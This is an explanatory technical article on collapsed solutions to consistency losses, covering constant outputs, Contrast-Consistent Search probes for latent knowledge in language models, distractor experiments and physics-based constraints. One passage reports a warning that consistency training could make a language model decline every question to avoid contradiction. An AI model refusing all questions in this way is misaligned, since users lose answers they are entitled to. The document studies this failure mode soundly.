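# Degenerate and collapsed solutions to consistency losses in neural network training

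## What a consistency loss rewards and why a constant output can satisfy it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into an output. Most training compares each output with a supplied correct answer. A consistency loss is a training objective that instead penalizes disagreement among the network's own outputs on related inputs, or between its outputs and a stated rule, so it needs no correct answers. For instance, two crops of one photograph should get the same description, and two wordings of one question should get the same answer. Such pairs are easy to produce, whereas correct answers are expensive and sometimes nobody has them. But a network can often satisfy a consistency loss by ignoring its input. A degenerate solution is a setting of the weights that scores well on the consistency loss while the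 outputs carry little or no information about the input, and a network that ends up in one has collapsed.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The step size sets how far the weights move. Each step normally uses a batch, a sample of perhaps a few hundred examples, because using all the examples every time would take too long.

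Some networks output a probability. For a yes-or-no question, they usually compute it with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. Other networks output an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the input. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely, as with a fair coin, which has an entropy of one bit.

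### The general form

In the simplest case the loss is an average over pairs of related inputs:

L(f) = average of d(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the network, x and x′ are the related inputs, and d measures how much two outputs disagree. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, and is often the squared distance. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a version general enough to cover language models. They score a whole set of inputs and outputs with a function φ that returns 0 when the outputs stand in the required relation and −1 when they do not, and training raises the average of φ. One of their examples is flattery. Two users ask leading questions about the flavouring MSG, one thinking it is harmful and the other thinking it is safe, and the two answers should agree.

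If the network returns the same output c for every input, then d(f(x), f(x′)) = d(c, c) = 0 for every pair, so the loss is zero. Since d is never negative, this is a global minimum for any choice of c. This argument does not depend on the architecture or the data, and collecting more pairs does not help, because the constant output satisfies the new pairs too.

A constant output can also satisfy rules that don't require outputs to match. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one, the model can assign 50% to every statement. If the rule is a logical constraint, the model can give every example the same permitted combination of truth values. Pres and colleagues warn that a language model could become so cautious that it trivially avoids contradiction, as a model that declines every question would.

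### Three outcomes with the same score

A constant output is only the most extreme way to satisfy a consistency loss. If a network f gives related inputs x and x′ the same output, then h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)) for any function h, so applying h to the outputs keeps the loss at zero no matter what h discards or rearranges.

Collapse is complete if h maps all outputs to one point, so that every input gets the same output, and partial if h merges only some outputs. For example, two classes may share one embedding. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) estimate that such a merger reduces classification accuracy by about 1/N when there are N equally common classes. In a network that outputs probabilities, one answer may be less probable than some other answer on every input, so the network never picks it. *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2024)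 calls this cluster collapse.

Embeddings can also differ between inputs yet occupy only a few of the available dimensions, which is called dimensional collapse. Meta AI's *Understanding dimensional collapse* describes a test on SimCLR, a method that pulls together the embeddings of several views (altered copies) of one image and pushes apart the embeddings of different images. The pushing prevents complete collapse, but about 30 of the embeddings' singular values, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each independent direction, had still dropped to zero.

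Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, found a partial collapse that the usual checks miss. They split 57,903 scientific articles into parts such as claim, method and result, hid one part of each article, and trained a network to predict the hidden part's embedding from the remaining parts. The target embedding came from a slowly updated copy of the same network. They then had the model rank the whole collection to find the true hidden part. A perfect ranking would have scored about 14.4 bits. The trained model scored 0.00, no better than random order, while a plain average of the visible parts' input features scored 14.28. Of the variation in the trained embeddings, 99.61% encoded which kind of part was missing and 0.39% which article it came from.

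They explain that the input states which kind of part to predict, so if the prediction and target both use one fixed vector per kind, they match exactly and the loss is zero. A network that gives different articles different embeddings can also reach zero loss, provided the visible parts determine the hidden one, and the loss does not distinguish between the two solutions. A simple classifier using the embeddings still identified an article's research field with an accuracy of 0.871, which would normally be taken as a sign that the embeddings were good. These results come from one preprint about one collection of articles, but the proof does not depend on the collection.

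The function h may also relabel outputs without losing information. A classifier that swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" is exactly as consistent as one that labels both correctly. The output may also have nothing to do with the animal. Two crops of a cat photograph share the camera's colour cast as well as the cat, so a network that reports only the colour cast is also perfectly consistent. A test for constant outputs misses both failures because the outputs vary with the input. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) distinguishes collapse from a milder problem, representation mixing, in which the embedding keeps the information about the underlying state but its coordinates mix the factors that produced the data, so a single coordinate doesn't correspond to a single factor.

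### One weight, fifty steps

Gradient descent may not find a degenerate solution even if one exists, but it does in the following example, which is small enough to work by hand.

Let the network have a single weight w and compute f(x) = wx. Each input is a signal u plus noise, and the two copies share the signal but not the noise: x = u + e and x′ = u + e′. The loss is

L = average of (wx − wx′)² = w² × average of (x − x′)² = w²s²

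where s² is the mean squared difference between the copies. The signal has dropped out. Since x − x′ = e − e′, the value of s² depends on the noise alone, and a stronger signal would change nothing in what follows. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2ws². Take s² = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1. The slope is then simply w, and each step replaces w by w − 0.1w = 0.9w.

| Step | w | Loss |
|---|---|---|
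| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0074 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.000013 |

The network has learned nothing, even though the loss has fallen by a factor of more than 37,000 and its graph would look like that of an excellent run.

Because w never reaches exactly zero, multiplying the final output by about 194 would recover x. This is of little practical help in larger networks. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a paper on detectors of synthetic speech, reports runs in which the network's internal output varied by only 0.0003 to 0.0006 between recordings, or not at all, and one detector gave every recording the same score. The paper lists these runs at chance level because any ranking they produced would reflect only noise.

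### Whether training gets there

In the one-weight network, the copies agree only when w = 0, so every training step moves w towards 0. Yao and colleagues analyse a model that can also reach zero loss without collapsing. It has no network, and training moves the embeddings directly. Each example and each class label has an embedding, and the loss is the squared distance between each example's embedding and its label's. Putting every embedding at the same point would give zero loss. But if each example belongs to a single class, the classes do not merge. Each label settles at a weighted average of where it and its examples started, and since the classes started in different places, they finish in different places.

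Then the researchers let a fraction r of the examples belong to all classes at once, to represent wrong labels, ambiguous data or a network too weak to fit everything. At equilibrium, each label embedding vᵢ must now equal (1 − r)vᵢ + rv̄, where v̄ is the average over all labels. For any r above zero, this forces vᵢ = v̄, so every class ends at the same point. In this model, then, the embeddings are pulled towards a constant by disagreement that they cannot remove in any other way. All of the one-weight network's disagreement is of this kind. The embeddings fit the ordinary examples at a rate γ, which depends on the step size, while the classes merge at a rate of roughly γr. With 5% of conflicting examples, collapse takes about twenty times as long as learning.

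Yao and colleagues saw the same delay when they trained real networks with adjustable label embeddings on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The loss kept falling throughout, but accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined.

Starting conditions matter as well. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) acknowledges that a constant feature vector would minimize its loss, but the method starts with a different target for each image and did not collapse to a constant in the reported experiments. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analyse the stability of near-zero weights in a linear network that predicts a target embedding produced by a trailing copy of itself. One force shrinks the weights, as in the example above, and another, from the match between prediction and target, makes them grow. The weights move away from zero if the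 ratio of growth to shrinkage is above 1 and fall back if it is below 1. This ratio can differ between directions of the embedding, so some directions may survive while others shrink to zero. Experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data matched the predicted boundary, though the theory covers only the early part of training.

*Collapse, Not Invariance* closely examines four collapsed runs. Three began from the same random seed, and the paper considers the seed as plausible a trigger for collapse as the objective. The networks collapsed even though they had correct labels to learn from.

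### Early encounters and the usual remedy

The problem is about as old as the method. In 1992 Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, replaced the external teacher with agreement between small network modules. Each module received a different patch of a stereo image pair, and because depth is what neighbouring patches have in common, the modules learned to extract depth. The obvious way to make two outputs agree is to minimize their squared difference. Becker and Hinton's *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities* explains why they did not: this usually leads both modules to the same constant output. What they wanted was close agreement relative to how much the outputs vary, and for outputs a and b they maximized

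I = ½ log [V(a + b) / V(a − b)]

where V is the variance over the training cases. In the one-weight network both variances contain the factor w², which cancels, so shrinking w gains nothing.

Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994), in *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, trained two networks with identical weights on pairs of signatures to detect forgeries. The target cosine between the two output vectors was 1 for two genuine signatures by the same person, and −1 or −0.9 for a genuine signature and a forgery. A constant output gives a cosine of 1 for every pair, which is correct for the genuine pairs, half of the training set, but at or near the maximum error for the rest. The paper does not discuss constant outputs, and did not need to, because the forgery pairs penalize them. It does report the surprising finding that half of the 76 output dimensions in one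 network were redundant, which today looks like a harmless dimensional collapse.

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) write in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* that training on similar pairs alone "will usually lead to a collapsed solution", because a constant output makes the loss zero. Their loss is ½D² for a similar pair, where D is the distance between the two outputs, and ½ max(0, m − D)² for a dissimilar pair, where m is a fixed margin. They compare this to springs that pull similar points together at any distance and push dissimilar points away until they are m apart. A constant output therefore has a loss of ½m² on every dissimilar pair. The method needs a rule for deciding which pairs are dissimilar. In one experiment on handwritten fours and nines, they treated each image as similar to its five nearest neighbours and dissimilar to everything else. This gave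 30,000 similar pairs and about 18 million dissimilar ones, many of which must have shown the same digit.

Most later remedies likewise add an anti-collapse term to the agreement loss, meaning any term that increases the loss of degenerate solutions. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves for several such terms that a constant output makes the agreement loss zero but the added term strictly positive, so the constant is not the global minimum if some informative network achieves a lower total. The added term may reward embeddings for differing across a batch. When the outputs are probabilities, two entropies can serve as the added term, as in *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. One part of that loss favours low entropy on each example, and another favours using all answers in set proportions over the whole data set.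 For a yes-or-no question with equal proportions, a constant 50% gets the proportions right but has the highest possible entropy on every example, while a constant "yes" has zero entropy but gets the proportions wrong.

The proportions are an assumption about the data, and they are not always visible in the formula. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) show in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several popular methods which spread embeddings out also favour clusters of roughly equal size, and that their features become less useful for recognizing objects when the batches are not balanced in this way. As other safeguards for language models, Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency training with ordinary objectives that reward helpful, specific answers, or penalizing drift from the original model. Other methods leave constant outputs among the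 minima of the loss but change the path of training, chiefly through stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target.

Even with an anti-collapse term, the loss is not a reliable gauge of collapse. According to *UWM-JEPA* (2026), the total loss in such methods tends to level off near the same non-zero value in collapsed and healthy networks, so the training curves can look almost identical. The paper instead checks for collapse by testing whether a linear predictor fitted to the embeddings can recover relevant quantities on data the network has not seen.

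## Answers of 50% when a statement and its negation must sum to one

A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat a common misconception even if its internal activity carries enough information to identify it as false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to recover that information without using any correct answers. CCS trains a small classifier to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. Answering 50% to everything satisfies this rule, so CCS adds a second term that penalizes that answer. Later work found that the second term does much more than penalize 50% answers, and that most of the method's accuracy depends on it.

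### From a question to a pair of probabilities

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair by appending each answer in turn, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the language model on both texts and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, usually at the last word of each text. CCS never changes the language model's weights.

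The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then does the same for the "No" texts.

A probe, meaning a small classifier that works on another network's activations, then turns each centred vector φ into a probability σ(θᵀφ + b). Here σ is the sigmoid function, θ is the probe's list of weights, and b is a single number added to every score. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss on one question is

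(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term. The second is a confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 or 1 on each example. Some values show how they interact:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

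The consistency term alone is minimized by answering 50% to everything, and the confidence term alone is minimized by a probe that calls every text false. Their sum penalizes both solutions. If both probabilities equal k, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1, which is lowest at k = 0.4 rather than 0.5. The minimum is below 0.5 because the confidence term favors only probabilities near 0. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this asymmetry by taking the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ before squaring, so that the constants 0.4 and 0.6 tie at a loss of 0.20.

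The last row of the table includes another degenerate solution, a probe that answers "yes" to every question. Its p⁺ is always 1 and its p⁻ is always 0, so its loss is zero. The centring rules this probe out. After the subtraction, the scores θᵀφ + b average exactly b over both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, so no linear probe can score every "Yes" text above every "No" text.

Centring therefore partly acts like a balance term, which rewards using all answers about equally often, and it similarly assumes that the answers are roughly balanced. Suppose that truth separates the two scores of a pair by +d when the answer is yes and by −d when it is no, and that 95% of the answers are yes. The average separation is 0.9d. Subtracting it leaves +0.1d for the yes questions and −1.9d for the no questions. The signs are still right, but a little noise will now flip many of the yes answers. Burns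 and colleagues used equal numbers of each answer, so this problem did not arise in their experiments.

To make a prediction, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, but they also describe a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides of 0.5, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is also false, and the side it falls on is the one that means "no".

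Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten data sets. When one model that had trained on most of the test material was excluded, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with correct labels. They also tried prefacing the questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They add that a preface of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop may come from the unusual format rather than the falsehoods.

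These figures need a baseline, because a classifier whose labels can be flipped afterwards never scores below 50%. In a similar comparison, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) reports that probes with random weights averaged 63.9%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for training on labels.

### Two routes to the 50% solution

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), Schouten and Bloem asked what the confidence term contributes. Their probe has no b, so it gives 50% to every text exactly when θᵀφ = 0 for every text. This happens if all the weights in θ are zero, or if θ points in a direction along which the activations do not vary. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 activation dimensions, for example, there are at least 3,096 independent directions without variation.

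If the confidence term served only to prevent the 50% solution, then closing both routes should make it unnecessary. Schouten and Bloem closed the first by fixing the length of θ at one. For the second, they used singular value decomposition to re-express the activations in terms of only those directions in which the training data vary. They ran the experiment on a middle layer of Llama-2-7b, with 30 random starts for each of five data sets on which ordinary CCS works well. Mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

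| Data set | Both terms | Confidence term only | Consistency term only | Consistency term only, both routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Closing the routes did not raise the average over the five data sets, which fell from 65% to 64%. Removing the consistency term lowered the average by less than two points, even though the method is named after consistency.

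A probe can come very close to the 50% solution without reaching it. For one contrast pair, one possible direction for θ might give the two texts scores of 2 and −1.8, which become probabilities of 0.881 and 0.142. Another might give scores of 0.03 and 0.02, or probabilities of 0.508 and 0.505. The first direction separates the texts well, while the second puts both on the same side. Yet the consistency term is about 0.0005 for the first and 0.00016 for the second, so the useless direction is better on this measure. The one-weight network of the previous section could reduce the consistency term to zero by shrinking its output. A probe of fixed length cannot shrink, but it can lower the term by turning towards a direction that gives both texts scores close to zero.

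The confidence term ranks the two directions in the opposite order, with a value of 0.014 for the first and 0.24 for the second in its symmetric form. If the length of θ is fixed, θ can only produce extreme probabilities by pointing where the activations spread out most. Schouten and Bloem checked this by comparing the learned directions with the data's principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data varies along them. On the IMDb reviews, probes trained on the consistency term alone were nearly orthogonal to the first few components, while those trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first.

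Building the summing rule into the probe does not rule out a constant answer of 50% either. In *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) pass the two scores through a final step that forces the probabilities to sum to one, which makes a consistency term redundant. Their loss combines a variant of the confidence term with a term that rewards entropy. They state that the probabilities collapse to 0.5 without the first term and to 0 and 1 without the second. Even with both terms, some of their probes gave 0.5 for everything when they used the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs. They did not see this with smooth activation functions.

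### Measuring disagreement relative to spread

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the confidence term is a crude substitute for what one really wants, which is a disagreement that is small compared with the variation along the same direction. For a pair with scores a and b, the rule asks for a + b = 0. Their ratio version therefore looks for the direction with the smallest value of

sum of (a + b)² / sum of (a² + b²)

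over all pairs. In the example above, the ratio is 0.0055 for the good direction and 1.9 for the useless one, out of a possible 2. Rescaling θ leaves the ratio unchanged, as with Becker and Hinton's measure from 1992. In fact, if the sign of b is flipped, the direction that minimizes the ratio also maximizes their measure.

A second version subtracts one sum from the other instead of dividing them. Both versions are eigenvalue problems, a standard type of matrix equation with an exact solution, so they don't need gradient descent or depend on a random start. They also return a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its relative consistency.

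The difference and ratio versions are more stable than CCS but not more accurate. On Amazon reviews, where CCS is reliable, all three methods reached 94% accuracy when probing the answer word. On SNLI, a data set of inferences about pictures, CCS scored between 49% and 90% depending on the random start, with a median of 86%, while the difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%.

The list of eigenvalues is arguably the more useful output. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest, as expected if the pairs differ in a single respect. On COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning, two stand out, and no method did much better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem examined the COPA examples with the most extreme scores along the top direction and found that it separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. For "The host served dinner to his guests", for example,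 it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of the 30 CCS runs, but identifying that direction required labels.

An earlier objective from the same group also works without a confidence term. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) look for a flat surface such that reflecting one text's activations in it gives the other's. A direction along which the activations don't vary doesn't help, because reflecting along it leaves them unchanged and the two texts as far apart as before. They report more stable training and otherwise similar performance. Schouten and Bloem later showed that, with squared distances, this objective has the same solution as their difference version.

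### Definite answers and prominent features

One assumption behind the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues state explicitly, is that the questions are clear-cut. They describe the term as a version of the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. But a probability can fall short of certainty for good reasons. If p⁺ = p and p⁻ = 1 − p, the consistency term is zero and the loss is the square of the smaller probability. A well-founded 70% chance of rain therefore has a loss of 0.09. The correct answer about a fair coin has a loss of 0.25, which is higher than that of the best constant answer, while certainty that the coin will land on a particular side has a loss of zero.

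The probe's outputs should therefore not be read as degrees of belief. Fry and colleagues compared probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, using reading-comprehension questions from BoolQ. Outputs looked far more confident on the encoder, which reads the text, than on the decoder, which writes the answer, but accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. They also found that CCS can classify well with its probabilities bunched tightly around 0.5. A probe may thus look collapsed when it is not, because its predictions depend only on which of the two texts has the higher score.

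The second assumption is that the wanted feature is among the most prominent ones, meaning that activations vary a lot along it. Burns and colleagues presented this as a discovery about language models. They took the difference between the two activation vectors of each pair, found the direction in which these differences vary most, and classified by that alone. This method does not require probabilities to sum to one, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agree on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

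These numbers support the claim that truth is often prominent in such data sets. They also mean that the consistency rule can explain little of CCS's success. CCS usually fails when truth is not prominent, as with the pleasant and unpleasant outcomes in COPA.

### Any yes-no feature can reach the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions, not only truth. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 for the rest. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are at their minimum of zero.

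A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid does not reach them. The second theorem covers this case with the symmetric confidence term. Given any probe and any pattern of yes and no answers, we can replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the pattern. The consistency term becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which equals its old value, and the confidence term still takes the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The new probe therefore gives the chosen pattern with the same loss on every question, so all 2ⁿ patterns on n questions have the same loss. The argument fails for the original confidence term, which has an asymmetry that nobody has a reason to want, because flipping (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.40.

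The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions but not, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Counting letters may well be impossible for any linear probe. Which feature the probe learns depends on what the activations contain and how prominent each feature is, so they ran experiments.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" reports experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. In one experiment, a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", was added to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random initialization, a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt described an expert called Alice and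 gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the examples in the prompt explained that Alice answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Nearly half of the probes gave her wrong answers for texts about companies but answered well on other topics.

The strength of these effects depends on the model. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was further trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern only after Alice's opinion was repeated several times, and its accuracy stayed high in the company test. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probes may not track opinions themselves. In the film-review test, the feature could be whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

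### Replies to the distractor experiments

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests how "Banana" could mislead a contrast method even though the same word ends both texts of a pair. Language models seem to represent a combination of features along its own direction. Suppose that, along one such direction, the label "positive" scores 5 higher than "negative" when "Banana" follows, but only 1 higher when "Shed" follows. The centring step subtracts the average gap of 3, which leaves +2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair. This signal is consistent and confident but unrelated to the review.

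Their remedy is to centre within groups. They average the two activation vectors of each pair, which should cancel anything that differs between the texts, including truth. A clustering algorithm then groups these averages, and CCS centres and rescales each cluster separately. In the example, the "Banana" pairs would lose their gap of 5 and the "Shed" pairs their gap of 1, so the distractor disappears.

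On the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS with random words from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of the greatest-variance method from 0.51 to 0.81. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.94. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the greatest-variance method improved only from 0.68 to 0.69. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues reported, and they could not reproduce the company result on any of three models.

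Cluster normalization assumes that the distractor forms visible clusters and that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say the second assumption needs further study. Each cluster must also contain both kinds of answer. If every correct answer in a cluster is "yes", the centring removes truth along with the distractor. The method also does not remove a feature that differs between the two texts of a pair. Farquhar and colleagues showed that an instruction to take questions literally, or to answer as a careful professor, changes a probe's accuracy. Laurito and colleagues found the same on a set of tricky factual claims. CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with the professor prompt, and after cluster normalization it scored 0.65 and 0.76.

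Fry and colleagues changed the objective instead. They fix the length of θ and minimize

λ × average of (a + b)² − (1 − λ) × average of (a − b)²

where a and b are again the scores of a pair and λ sets the balance between the two parts. At λ = 0.5 this has the same solution as the difference version of Schouten and Bloem. With λ tuned for accuracy, the average rose to 75.6%, from 71.1% for CCS, but the tuning used correct labels. Fry and colleagues themselves attribute the success of CCS to the contrast pairs and not to the form of the loss, having found several quite different objectives that did about as well.

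None of these replies affects the theorems, but they change which feature training is likely to find. Cluster normalization is a real improvement when someone already knows about the distractor. Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency rules might exclude oddities like "Banana". They worry more about features that represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Such features help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that truth-like features may be few enough to list and check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it. Nobody has counted them, so the disagreement remains open. Even if the list were short, choosing from it would take evidence from outside the loss.

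### Forecasts that are coherent but empty

Forecasting brings in more rules because the questions overlap. Someone who gives probabilities for A and for B can also give them for "A and B", for "A or B", and for B given A. A constant 50% passes some of the resulting checks and fails others. Another empty forecast gives the same weight to every possible world, meaning every way that things could turn out. Two unrelated events make four worlds with a weight of ¼ each, and three exclusive options, such as three candidates of whom one must win, make three worlds with a weight of ⅓ each.

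| Check | Constant 50% | Equal weight for every world |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1: passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1: passes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 1 = 1: passes | 1 = 0.75 + 0.25: passes |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.5 against 0.25: fails | 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5: passes |
| Three exclusive options sum to 1 | 1.5: fails | ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1: passes |

Additional consistency checks would catch a forecaster that always answers 50%, but no consistency check would catch one that gives every possible world equal weight. The second forecaster's probability for an event is the total weight of the worlds in which the event happens. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, its answers satisfy all the rules of probability. But it uses no information beyond the list of possibilities, so in an election it gives a hopeless candidate the same chance as the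 favourite.

The same reasoning applies to any other set of weights. Putting all the weight on a single world is coherent even if that world is badly wrong. Adding a confidence term would therefore not fix such a loss. The term would penalize equal weights and lead to certainty about some world, but it would not determine which one.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes separates these cases. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), is 0.25 for a constant 50%. Complete certainty scores 0 if it is always right and 1 if it is always wrong. An informed forecaster can score below 0.25 on evenly balanced questions, but calculating the score requires the correct answers, which a consistency loss is meant to make unnecessary.

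Equal weights are not fully neutral, because they depend on how someone lists the possible worlds. If the list is "rain" and "no rain", the chance of rain is ½, but if it is "rain", "snow" and "dry", the chance is ⅓. Each forecast is coherent on its own list, so consistency checks give no reason to prefer one list over the other.

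## Constant predictions that satisfy logical and physical constraints

Unlike the rules of probability, which apply to any set of forecasts, some rules hold only in a particular domain, such as that a thrown object follows a parabola or that a route between two places must be an unbroken path. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) tested whether rules of this kind could replace labels. They trained networks for three image tasks on constraints alone and used labels only for evaluation. In one task, the constraint ruled out constant outputs. Constant outputs satisfied the constraints in the other two, where training succeeded only after Stewart and Ermon added terms to the loss.

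### A falling pillow and a walking man

For the first task, Stewart and Ermon used a laptop webcam to film 65 throws of a pillow at ten frames per second, which gave 602 images. A small network took one frame at a time and returned one number, which was meant to be the pillow's height. Gravity fixes how sharply the pillow's path curves, but the starting height and speed differ between throws. To compute the loss, they therefore fitted the closest parabola with the correct curvature to the outputs for each group of five consecutive frames, and added up the distances between the outputs and this parabola.

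On new images, the outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with the true heights. A network trained on labels reached 94.5%, and random outputs would average 12.1%. Stewart and Ermon point out that the network trained on labels had a somewhat easier task, because it predicted the height in pixels and did not need to account for the pillow's distance from the camera.

A constant output does badly on this loss because five equal numbers lie on a flat line, while the loss expects a curve. In the published equation, gravity contributes −9.8t² to the height after t seconds. (The usual factor of ½ is missing, but this only changes the units of the output.) Over five frames taken 0.1 seconds apart, the closest straight line misses this curve by a total of 0.784, which is the loss for a constant output. More generally, if the outputs are λy + C, where y is the correct height and λ and C are any two numbers,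 the loss is 0.784 × |1 − λ|, which is zero only if λ = 1. C can take any value, so the network learns the height only up to an added constant.

The second task was to find the horizontal position of a person walking across the frame, using 507 images from 11 walks. People walk at a roughly constant speed over a short time, so Stewart and Ermon removed gravity from the equation and fitted a straight line instead of a parabola. If y now stands for the correct position, the outputs λy + C lie on a straight line for every λ, including λ = 0, where the output is C for every image. They found this constant solution very easy for a network to learn, and without a safeguard training always converged to it.

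A constraint is necessary if all correct outputs satisfy it, and sufficient if only correct outputs do. The constant-speed rule is necessary but far from sufficient. The free-fall rule is not sufficient either, since it also permits the height plus any multiple of the elapsed time, but a network can't easily compute that answer because a single frame contains little information about how much time has passed. Stewart and Ermon openly rely on some luck, hoping that wrong solutions are "either nonexistent or too strange to converge to". A constant output is not strange, and a network could realistically converge to one whenever it satisfies the constraint for every input, as it does with steady walking.

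To exclude constants, Stewart and Ermon added a spread term that rewards a larger standard deviation among the five outputs. This term alone would reward ever larger values of λ, so they also penalized outputs below 0 or above 10. The weights were 0.6 for the spread and 0.8 for the range. Five evenly spaced outputs from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3.54, which makes the loss 2.1 lower than for a constant. Stretching them by one more unit would lower the spread term by 0.21 but raise the range penalty by 0.8. The spread term relies on the person moving in every clip. If someone stood still, the loss would favour outputs that moved anyway. Stewart and Ermon mention that they could instead have rescaled the outputs to a standard size and measured their deviation from a straight line, which is close to Becker and Hinton's idea from 1992.

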